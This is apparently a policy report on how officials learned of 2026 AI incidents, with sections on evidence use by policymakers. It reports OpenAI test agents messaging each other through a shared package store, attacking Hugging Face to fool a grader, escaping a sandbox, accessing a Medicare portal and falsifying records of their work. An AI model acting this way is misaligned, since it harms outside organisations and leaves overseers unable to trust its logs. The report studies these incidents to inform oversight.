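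When Anthropic announced the model on April 7, it said it had been discussing the model's abilities in attack and defense with US officials, but it did not name the officials. It also gave about 50 companies access so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before other developers built similar models. Giving companies that time is a good reason to hold back a model, but it doesn't explain why some officials should learn about it earlier than others.

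The channels worked fairly well here. AISI published its own tests within two weeks, so officials didn't have to rely on Anthropic's description. House Homeland Security Committee staff had a classified briefing that month, and committee members saw a demonstration in May. In June the president signed an order on early access to such models.

Anthropic told Washington what it had found, but it had no duty to, and a company that expected trouble from regulators might have been less forthcoming. Trump had revoked the federal duty to report on powerful models in training, and the internal-use summaries that California requires go to a state office that can't easily share them. Even with Anthropic's disclosure, most lawmakers learned about the model from the announcement.

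### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

On July 8, OpenAI began a round of tests on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave one another messages, and on July 11 they began attacking Hugging Face.

*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story carried by iTnews, cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI didn't notice the intrusion until well after Hugging Face had dealt with it and the FBI had heard about it. The FBI could therefore have known about the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Arkolith's *OpenAI Models Put AI Security Controls on Trial* dates Hugging Face's first public disclosure to July 16.

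On July 21, OpenAI acknowledged that one of its models had caused the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that a day earlier the company had described a separate incident, in which a pre-release model escaped its sandbox, a sealed testing environment, and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. An official who followed the news would have heard of two escapes in two days, both disclosed by the company responsible.

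OpenAI released more details slowly. On July 23 its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. The next day, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would publish a technical report after a review with external advisers, but had not given a date. By July 29 Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its first post, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's report, which suggests it could have published more of the basic facts itself before finishing its review.

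OpenAI failed to notice the incident mainly because it was not looking. OpenAI states in its technical report that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The company had apparently protected the systems it sells better than an internal hacking test, where a mistake could do more damage. It plans to monitor agents' written reasoning more widely and to centralize its incident response.

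Governments could act on the news once it was public. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, warned businesses and government bodies about the incident on July 24. On August 5, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the US administration was working with companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers criticized its approach as "ad-hoc".

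Some legislators tried to change the law before an independent account existed. By August 24, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add model containment requirements to the FRONTIER Act and bring the bill to a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). METR published its investigation on August 26.

### METR's investigation and what it left out

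METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account of the break-in. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, worked at OpenAI for six days in total. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July but invited them back twice in August, after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps.

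OpenAI gave the three reviewers more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The reviewers couldn't read all of this in the time they had, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. METR also used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

METR's account explains how a test turned into an attack:

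1. Some of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages.
2. They turned the store into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it.
3. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the hidden text that proves a successful hack.
4. They believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the text, so they looked for ways to fool it.
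5. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the scoring system worked, not to steal answers.

METR understands that the check the agents feared didn't exist, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, and METR found some false entries in about 7 percent of the records it evaluated. An investigator who relied only on such records could miss something.

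OpenAI limited the report to the period from June 26 to July 13. The report doesn't cover earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's investigation of the break-in. The most detailed independent account therefore doesn't show when OpenAI's staff first noticed something wrong or what they did next, which is a large gap for a government that wants to know why it heard late.

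OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had more than 100. METR says it knows of no important redaction that the text doesn't mention. It stands by its conclusions, but admits that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and editing choices. This shows that depending on developers' invitations can influence how investigators write their reports.

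METR published the report on August 26, 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure and five weeks before the Senate hearing on the break-in. The report is one of the better results of the voluntary system because it gave senators an independent account to question witnesses about. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs caused the behavior. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but METR suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Some critics want a law that would give neutral investigators access after a serious incident, as air accident investigators have.

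California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, could uncover what METR was not allowed to examine. If the suit goes ahead, the company may have to hand over internal messages that show when its staff noticed the break-in and whom they told. Those messages would help lawmakers write better rules, but could take years to come out.

### An earlier incident that OpenAI kept quiet

Earlier in 2026, before the July break-in, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site in much the same way. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, and that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. If OpenAI had disclosed the incident in the spring, officials would have had a warning before July, but only if OpenAI's staff already understood what had happened.

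By September 5, OpenAI's security team had known for more than three weeks that an agent had entered an Australian government system, but the Australian agency concerned still did not know about it. That day, OpenAI said that it was reviewing how it reports such incidents and working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide", according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026).

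### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

Medicare is Australia's national health insurance system. In June, OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

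OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face break-in, and its security team had documented it by August 12. At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, Australian time, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. In the email, OpenAI explained the weakness, said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

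Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the email on the afternoon of September 11. They began checking whether the weakness was real after the weekend and confirmed it on September 15. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate the same day but did not ask OpenAI for details until September 22, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Guardian. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived. The institute, whose purpose is to understand risks from AI, learned of this one inside its own government later than the benefits agency's cybersecurity staff did.

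Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 23, while in New York for the UN General Assembly (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). On September 29, Stanciuc reported that the company had also set up a local task force on AI cyber risk (2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*).

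All four kinds of failure contributed to the delay.

| Period in 2026 | Days | What held up the news | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 18 to August 12 | Up to 55 | OpenAI had not reviewed the agent's run | Nobody had looked |
| August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 | OpenAI was still investigating | The finder had no clear duty to tell |
| September 10 to 19 | 9 | Staff read the email late, checked it and were slow to pass it on | The message arrived, but nobody acted on it quickly |
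| September 19 to 23 | 4 | The government knew but had not told the public | The message was secret |

OpenAI caused up to 84 days of the 97-day delay, but the government's nine days are harder to excuse because the message was already in its inbox. The government had some reason to stay silent for the last four days, since it needed to learn how serious the breach was. The documents show that staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready to.

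The company sent its warning to an inbox meant for the public, though it had access to the country's leaders and could have reached them faster. Albanese's deputy, Richard Marles, met Altman in September while Marles was acting prime minister. According to Bot Mutiny, Marles said that Altman did not mention the breach, though Altman may not have known about it.

### How OpenAI explained the delay

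OpenAI apologized for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the company explained that it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

Services Australia needed only the name of the portal, the date and a description of the weakness to start its own checks. OpenAI's wish to be accurate is understandable, since a false alarm wastes security staff's time. But the agency could still confirm on September 15 that the weakness existed, so it had probably been open the whole time OpenAI was preparing its account. Anyone else who found it during those weeks could have used it.

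OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon promised to notify affected parties immediately, to review tests going back to November 2025 and to monitor models more closely during training. He also supported mandatory reporting of breaches.

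Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that the company had found no unauthorized access to Australian government websites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". By the company's account, it has not had to act on that promise in Australia. Smalley notes, however, that Anthropic's models have escaped test environments and gained unauthorized access to outside organizations.

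### Whether the portal breach was a hack

Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, questioned whether the agent had broken in. Archived copies of the website showed that the site's code directed visitors to a data source that needed no password, so the agent may simply have followed the site's code. Ciaran Martin, who once ran Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs.

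The text of OpenAI's email, which came out later, weakens this argument. The agent had run commands on the server, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file. That goes well beyond reading a page that a website points to, even if poor security made it easy. Kwon called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated", which fits both accounts.

Whether the portal was badly configured matters for policymakers. If it was, the incident is better evidence of what AI agents will do to finish an ordinary research task than of how skilled they have become at hacking. A minister who heard only that AI had hacked Medicare could overestimate the agent's skill and miss that nobody had asked it to attack anything.

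### What a reporting duty would have changed

Existing reporting laws would have done little for Australia. A state official interpreted California's law as not covering even the far larger Hugging Face break-in. The EU's law sends incident reports to the EU's own AI Office, not to the Australian government.

If Australia had required developers to notify an affected agency within 72 hours of discovering a breach, the time limit New York has set for its own incident reports, Services Australia would have heard by about August 15, at least 26 days sooner than it did. That would still have been up to 58 days after the breach, because the 72 hours would not have started until OpenAI looked and found it. A deadline that runs from discovery also gives developers no incentive to look for breaches, and might discourage them from looking.

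Lawmakers could deal with this by requiring developers to monitor their internal agents while the agents are working. OpenAI's statement about its production guardrails suggests that it already has suitable tools. Agencies would also need one address for urgent reports, staffed at night and at weekends, and a rule on when to tell ministers. The Australian government could include all of these in the AI safety legislation it plans for 2027.

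The best record of any of these delays came from a parliament. The emails and messages about the portal became public on November 23 because a minister tabled them at Senator Fatima Payman's request. The US government has published no comparable record of when it learned of the Hugging Face break-in.

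## Whether expert evidence changes what policymakers believe

The prime minister's office heard about OpenAI's warning eight days after staff at Services Australia read it on September 11. Even evidence that reaches the right politician on time may change nothing, because the politician doubts it, misreads it or has no easy way to act on it. Economists have measured how often this happens with evidence on other subjects, such as taxes and schooling. There seem to be no comparable experiments on politicians and AI, so those studies are the best guide available.

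### Experiments on mayors, aid officials and cities

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a program for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. The researchers then offered each official the result of a real trial. On average, officials gave up about $36 worth of lottery tickets to see it. Those who saw a result generally moved their estimates toward it, and moved them further when the trial had many participants, though about a quarter did not change their estimates.

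The second experiment measured what mayors did. At a convention in 2016, the researchers invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute talk on evidence that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Another 937 mayors got no invitation. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32 percent of the uninvited mayors' municipalities were sending such letters. Attending the talk raised the chance that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage points. Only 38 percent of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation raised the chance by about four points on average. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation, with no research behind it, might have worked as well.

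Officials may accept evidence and still misjudge how much it should change their minds. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested this on 400 government officials, aid agency staff and researchers, most of whom they met through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. They compared people's answers with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct adjustment:

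new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (test result − old estimate)

*k* = (old uncertainty)² / ((old uncertainty)² + (test's uncertainty)²)

Suppose an official thinks a model can do 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks, give or take 10 points, and a test then reports 60 percent. If the test is also uncertain by 10 points, *k*, the weight on the test result, is one half, and the official should raise the estimate to 40 percent. If the test is uncertain by 30 points, *k* is one tenth, and the estimate should rise to only 24 percent.

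People in the study changed their beliefs more when results were better than they had expected. They also gave too little weight to a result's precision, though this finding was weaker. Vivalt and Coville calculated that after six studies, these habits would lead someone to think a program about 9 percent more effective than the evidence justified, and to have a range of plausible effects that was 31 percent too narrow. The government officials started with higher expectations than the researchers and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programs.

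METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. An official with the habits Vivalt and Coville describe would remember the 12 hours and forget the range. In their experiments, people responded better to a study's precision when they saw its sample size instead of a confidence interval. Officials may therefore take more notice of METR's warning that only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer than of its range.

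*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) examined 73 trials that 30 American cities had run to improve government letters and emails. The cities later adopted the tested version in 27 percent of cases. They adopted 30 percent of the versions that had clearly worked and 25 percent of those that had seemed to backfire. The strongest predictor of adoption was whether the city had already been sending a similar letter before the trial. Cities adopted the new wording 67 percent of the time if they had, and 12 percent of the time if the trial had introduced a new letter.

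City staff who said they remembered the results were right in 14 of 15 cases, so the cities had not forgotten them. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked staff what would help most, priority from their leaders was near the top of the answers and stronger evidence was near the bottom.

These findings suggest that evidence about AI will change existing routines much more easily than it will create new ones. Britain's cyber agency already advises businesses, so it can add AISI's latest findings to its advice. A legislature convinced by the same AISI findings may still have no regulator to instruct. The comparison is limited because no powerful industry opposes reminder letters, whereas AI companies have a large stake in the rules that govern them.

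Some officials may also discount evidence from elsewhere. Nakajima (2021) found that officials in American state and local education agencies preferred studies from places like their own, although the Brazilian officials in Hjort's study showed no such preference. Discounting such evidence about AI capabilities would usually be a mistake, because a model that can break into a network in a London test can do the same in Canberra.

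### What repeated polls show

Few polls have asked officials the same questions about AI more than once. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected US county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after ChatGPT had come out (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025).

| Local officials' views | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
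| The same, Republicans only | 43% | 68% |
| The same, Democrats only | 75% | 84% |
| AI's effects up to 2100 will be negative overall | 35% | 55% |
| AI's effects up to 2100 will be positive overall | 37% | 22% |

An 18-point rise in samples of this size is far too large to be chance, but Hatz and colleagues can't rule out causes other than ChatGPT. Expert evidence probably played only a small part, since 52 percent of the officials said they felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. The rise also makes the worry about chatbots less clear-cut, because the arrival of a popular chatbot coincided with more concern among officials in 2023, when the technology was a surprise. Someone who has used one for three years may react differently to the next version.

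The polls of Washington are less useful. The Penta survey that Hawkins reported was run in two successive years, but it measured whether policymakers consult AI, not what they think of it. In *The Canvass*, its poll of senior congressional staff, Punchbowl News asked what Congress was likely to pass. In 2024, 13 percent expected AI regulation that year. In April 2026, 11 percent expected a federal AI framework before the end of the current Congress. The questions were worded differently, but two years of briefings and much stronger models had evidently not led staff to expect a law.

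For *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), Zephaniah Roe used one AI model to search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress and another to score them. In January 2026, about 20 members seemed to take the prospect of AGI seriously, and the search found nothing substantial from 151 others. In November, Amram's *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (2026) found that 42 senators and 120 House members in the incoming Congress had made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously.

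Much of this apparent eightfold increase may come from the method. Amram asked about risk instead of AGI, used a different scoring guide and counted a newly elected Congress. He checked the AI's grades for nearly all senators but fewer of its grades for House members. Applying his scoring guide to statements made before January would show how much members had really changed.

Other polls have been taken only once and can serve as starting points. For Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a pollster asked 102 British MPs early in the year which argument against wider use of AI would most persuade MPs. Fraud and abuse came first (31 percent), followed by unpredictable harms (29 percent) and lost middle-income jobs (17 percent). DiMolfetta's *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (2026) reported on an American survey about the chance that humans lose control of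 AI, in which nearly half the respondents had worked for the Defense Department.

These polls all cover risk, regulation or use, but not whether AI is still improving, so they can't show whether expert evidence has corrected the belief that it has stalled.

### What moved politicians in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired a Senate hearing on AI that focused mostly on whether to block regulation. Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* reported no sign that anyone there saw AI as more than a very important ordinary tool. Weeks later, at a House hearing on competition with China, members showed an understanding of AI that, according to the publication Transformer, "would have been unthinkable just months ago". The two hearings had different members, so the contrast doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Cruz later championed a ban on state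 AI laws. By September 2026, according to Semafor, he was working with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune on a bill about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats.

This is one of the clearest changes by a named politician, though he may still want a federal law that overrides the states. LaCasse reports that sources told Semafor the bill was motivated largely by one resignation. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

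Coxon's post was expert opinion and contained no new test result. METR had published its detailed account of the Hugging Face break-in 13 days earlier, and it had not caused a comparable reaction. Coxon had also given up his equity in Anthropic, which made him more believable than someone with shares to protect, though it doesn't make his forecast right.

The alarm seems to have worked partly by giving members who were already worried a chance to act. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were soon pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. Both were on Roe's January list, as were Bernie Sanders, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, but Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune were not. In this case, alarm created the demand for experts, since the private briefing for senators described in The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes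 a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* took place on September 16, after the panic had begun.

Voters and companies were pushing in the same direction. Baeza Garcia's *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (2026) reported strong support for a federal AI agency in July. In October, most voters told Reuters/Ipsos that the administration and Congress weren't taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Voters were already worried before September, so their worry alone can't explain the timing, but elections two months away gave policymakers more to gain from acting. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists* (2026) described AI lobbying as already surging in March. LaCasse reports that OpenAI contacted congressional offices on September 9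 and urged members to "act now".

Many members did not change their minds. One senior Democrat on a House committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and told Solender that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility. The same member supported a select committee on AI because it would save staff from learning the subject. Republican leaders showed little urgency, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump still opposed regulation.

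In Britain, ministers' statements changed less because ministers were more concerned to begin with. In a written answer of December 17, 2025, Baroness Lloyd said the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". In another written answer, in March 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said many experts took the possible loss of control over AI seriously. Peter Kyle had already given a similar warning in Munich in early 2025. Lloyd's statement to the Lords in January 2026 is better evidence of expert influence, because she cited AISI's measurements and no incident or election explains the statement.

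The most detailed figures on briefings come from ControlAI's campaign. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a 2026 post co-written under the name lgonza, 125 British parliamentarians had signed the campaign's statement by May 5. About 48.5 percent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. Both writers disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. No one tracked similar politicians who had no meeting. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that a Labour MP introduced a bill written by ControlAI, but such bills very rarely become law.

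The post also counts at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered others by almost nine to one. The count shows who met ministers, but not whether the meetings changed what ministers thought.

| Change | Case for expert evidence | Main rival explanations | What would separate them |
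|---|---|---|---|
| Local US officials favor regulation, 2022 to 2023 | Weak; half felt poorly informed | ChatGPT and the news about it | Asking officials which briefings or reports they had seen |
| White House moves toward early testing of models, August 2025 to June 2026 | Strong; Anthropic reported what Mythos could do, and AISI's tests largely agreed | Press coverage after the leak; fear of attacks on American companies | Dated internal memos on the model |
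| Cruz and others draft a bill on catastrophic risk, September 2026 | Mixed; an insider's warning without new measurements | The summer's incidents, the elections and OpenAI's lobbying | Drafts of the bill from before September 8 |
| Parliamentarians sign ControlAI's statement, 2024 to 2026 | Moderate; about half signed after a briefing | People who accept meetings are already open to persuasion, and signing costs little | Briefing offices in random order |

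A briefing organization could run the last test at little extra cost. Suppose it chose 400 offices and invited a random 200 in spring and the rest in autumn. If 40 percent of the spring group attended, and by late summer 18 percent of the whole spring group backed independent testing, compared with 10 percent of the others, the invitation would have raised support by eight percentage points. Dividing by the 40 percent who attended gives an effect of about 20 points among the offices that attended, assuming the invitation had no effect on those that ignored it.

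### How much evidence to require before acting

Bengio and colleagues also describe the evidence dilemma that California's law is meant to ease. Researchers disagree about whether governments are more likely to go wrong by acting too early or waiting too long.

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, Arvind Narayanan and many other coauthors argued in *Science* in 2025 that AI policy should rest on scientific evidence and help produce it. They recommended encouraging companies to test models before release, requiring them to disclose more about their safety practices, protecting outside researchers and monitoring harm after release. Under this approach, an official should ask how much risk a new model adds beyond what people can already do with a search engine or older software. Mark Zuckerberg made a cruder version of this argument about Llama 2 in 2023.

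*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, warns that a high standard of proof can become an excuse for delay, as when tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research while evidence against their products accumulated. The paper also argues that the available evidence is skewed because it covers harms that are easy to measure or have happened before, and because companies choose much of what they disclose. It lists 15 goals for laws that would help governments find and study risks.

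Both groups want laws that generate evidence, so they disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. They differ mainly on what governments should do until that evidence arrives, and the answer depends partly on what a rule costs. If a rule costs *C* and would prevent a share *r* of a harm *H*, it is worth adopting when the probability of the harm exceeds *C* / (*r* × *H*).

In this example, a cyberattack would cause $10 billion in damage, and the figures for the rules are invented. A reporting rule that costs $10 million and would prevent 5 percent of the damage is worth adopting if the chance of the attack is above 2 percent. A licensing system that costs $1 billion and would prevent half the damage is worth adopting only if the chance is above 20 percent. Someone who thinks the chance is 5 percent should support the first and oppose the second. Whether there is "enough evidence to regulate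 AI" therefore depends on the rule. This calculation leaves out irreversible harms, which strengthen the case for acting early, and the difficulty of repealing some rules, which weakens it.

The events of 2026 support Casper and his colleagues on one point. When both papers came out, the risk of agents attacking outside companies on their own initiative was mostly theoretical, and governments that waited for a real case had few reporting duties in place when one occurred. The events also support Bommasani's group on another point, since METR's investigation gave senators independent facts to work from. The White House undermined both approaches when it told CAISI to pause its public reports, because lawmakers who wait for evidence won't get what their own government withholds.

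### Whether expert channels exaggerate

An official might reasonably suspect that all of this evidence is biased toward alarm. Developers attract investors and customers by calling their models powerful. Safety groups raise money from donors who fear AI, and testing institutes need a threat to justify their budgets. One foundation has funded several of the research groups that officials rely on. If everyone who briefs a minister gains from alarm, their agreement is only weak evidence that the alarm is justified.

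Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the most developed version of this skepticism in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that researchers first improve the methods, companies then turn them into products, and people and organizations slowly change how they work. Benchmarks measure only the first of these stages. Safety rules, unreliable products and old habits slow the later ones, especially where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI with familiar tools such as monitoring, audits and limits on access, and they think governments should prepare to withstand many kinds of harm instead of trying to restrict who has the technology.

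The essay does not claim that AI has stopped improving. In a follow-up that September, the two wrote that "normal" didn't mean mundane or predictable. In November 2025 they published a list of points of agreement with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who expect much faster change. Both sides thought existing benchmarks would soon saturate, models might still fail at ordinary tasks, and governments needed more capacity to follow what AI companies were doing. They also agreed that a very capable general AI, if it came soon, would not be a normal technology.

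Judging by results from 2026, experts have mostly underestimated AI's measured capabilities. AISI's public estimate of progress in hacking, the International AI Safety Report's figure for the length of tasks AI can complete, and experts' forecasts for mathematics were all too low. If institutes were inflating capabilities to win attention, their estimates should have been too high. Even Anthropic's claims about Mythos largely held up.

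Naam's data from OpenAI and Google, and Hong's trials at Epoch AI, both suggest that skeptics have been more accurate about how useful AI is at work. Exaggeration often arises when executives, advocates or journalists turn a narrow score into a claim about the economy.

The evidence on control is mixed. OpenAI's production guardrails would have flagged the Hugging Face break-in, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that familiar precautions work when people use them. But some of the agents falsified records of their own work, which makes monitoring harder. A skeptic can fairly call the break-in a security failure, though someone more worried can answer that a leading company made the mistake with some of the strongest models in the world.

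No test can yet settle claims about human extinction, so officials have to judge them by the arguments and the record of the people making them. Exaggeration would do the most harm here. Congress reacted more strongly to Coxon's forecast than to METR's measurements. If years pass without a catastrophe, members persuaded by the forecast may start to distrust the measurements too, although the two are separate claims. Briefers could reduce that risk by telling members which statements rest on tests, which rest on judgment, and what result within the next year would show that the briefers were wrong.
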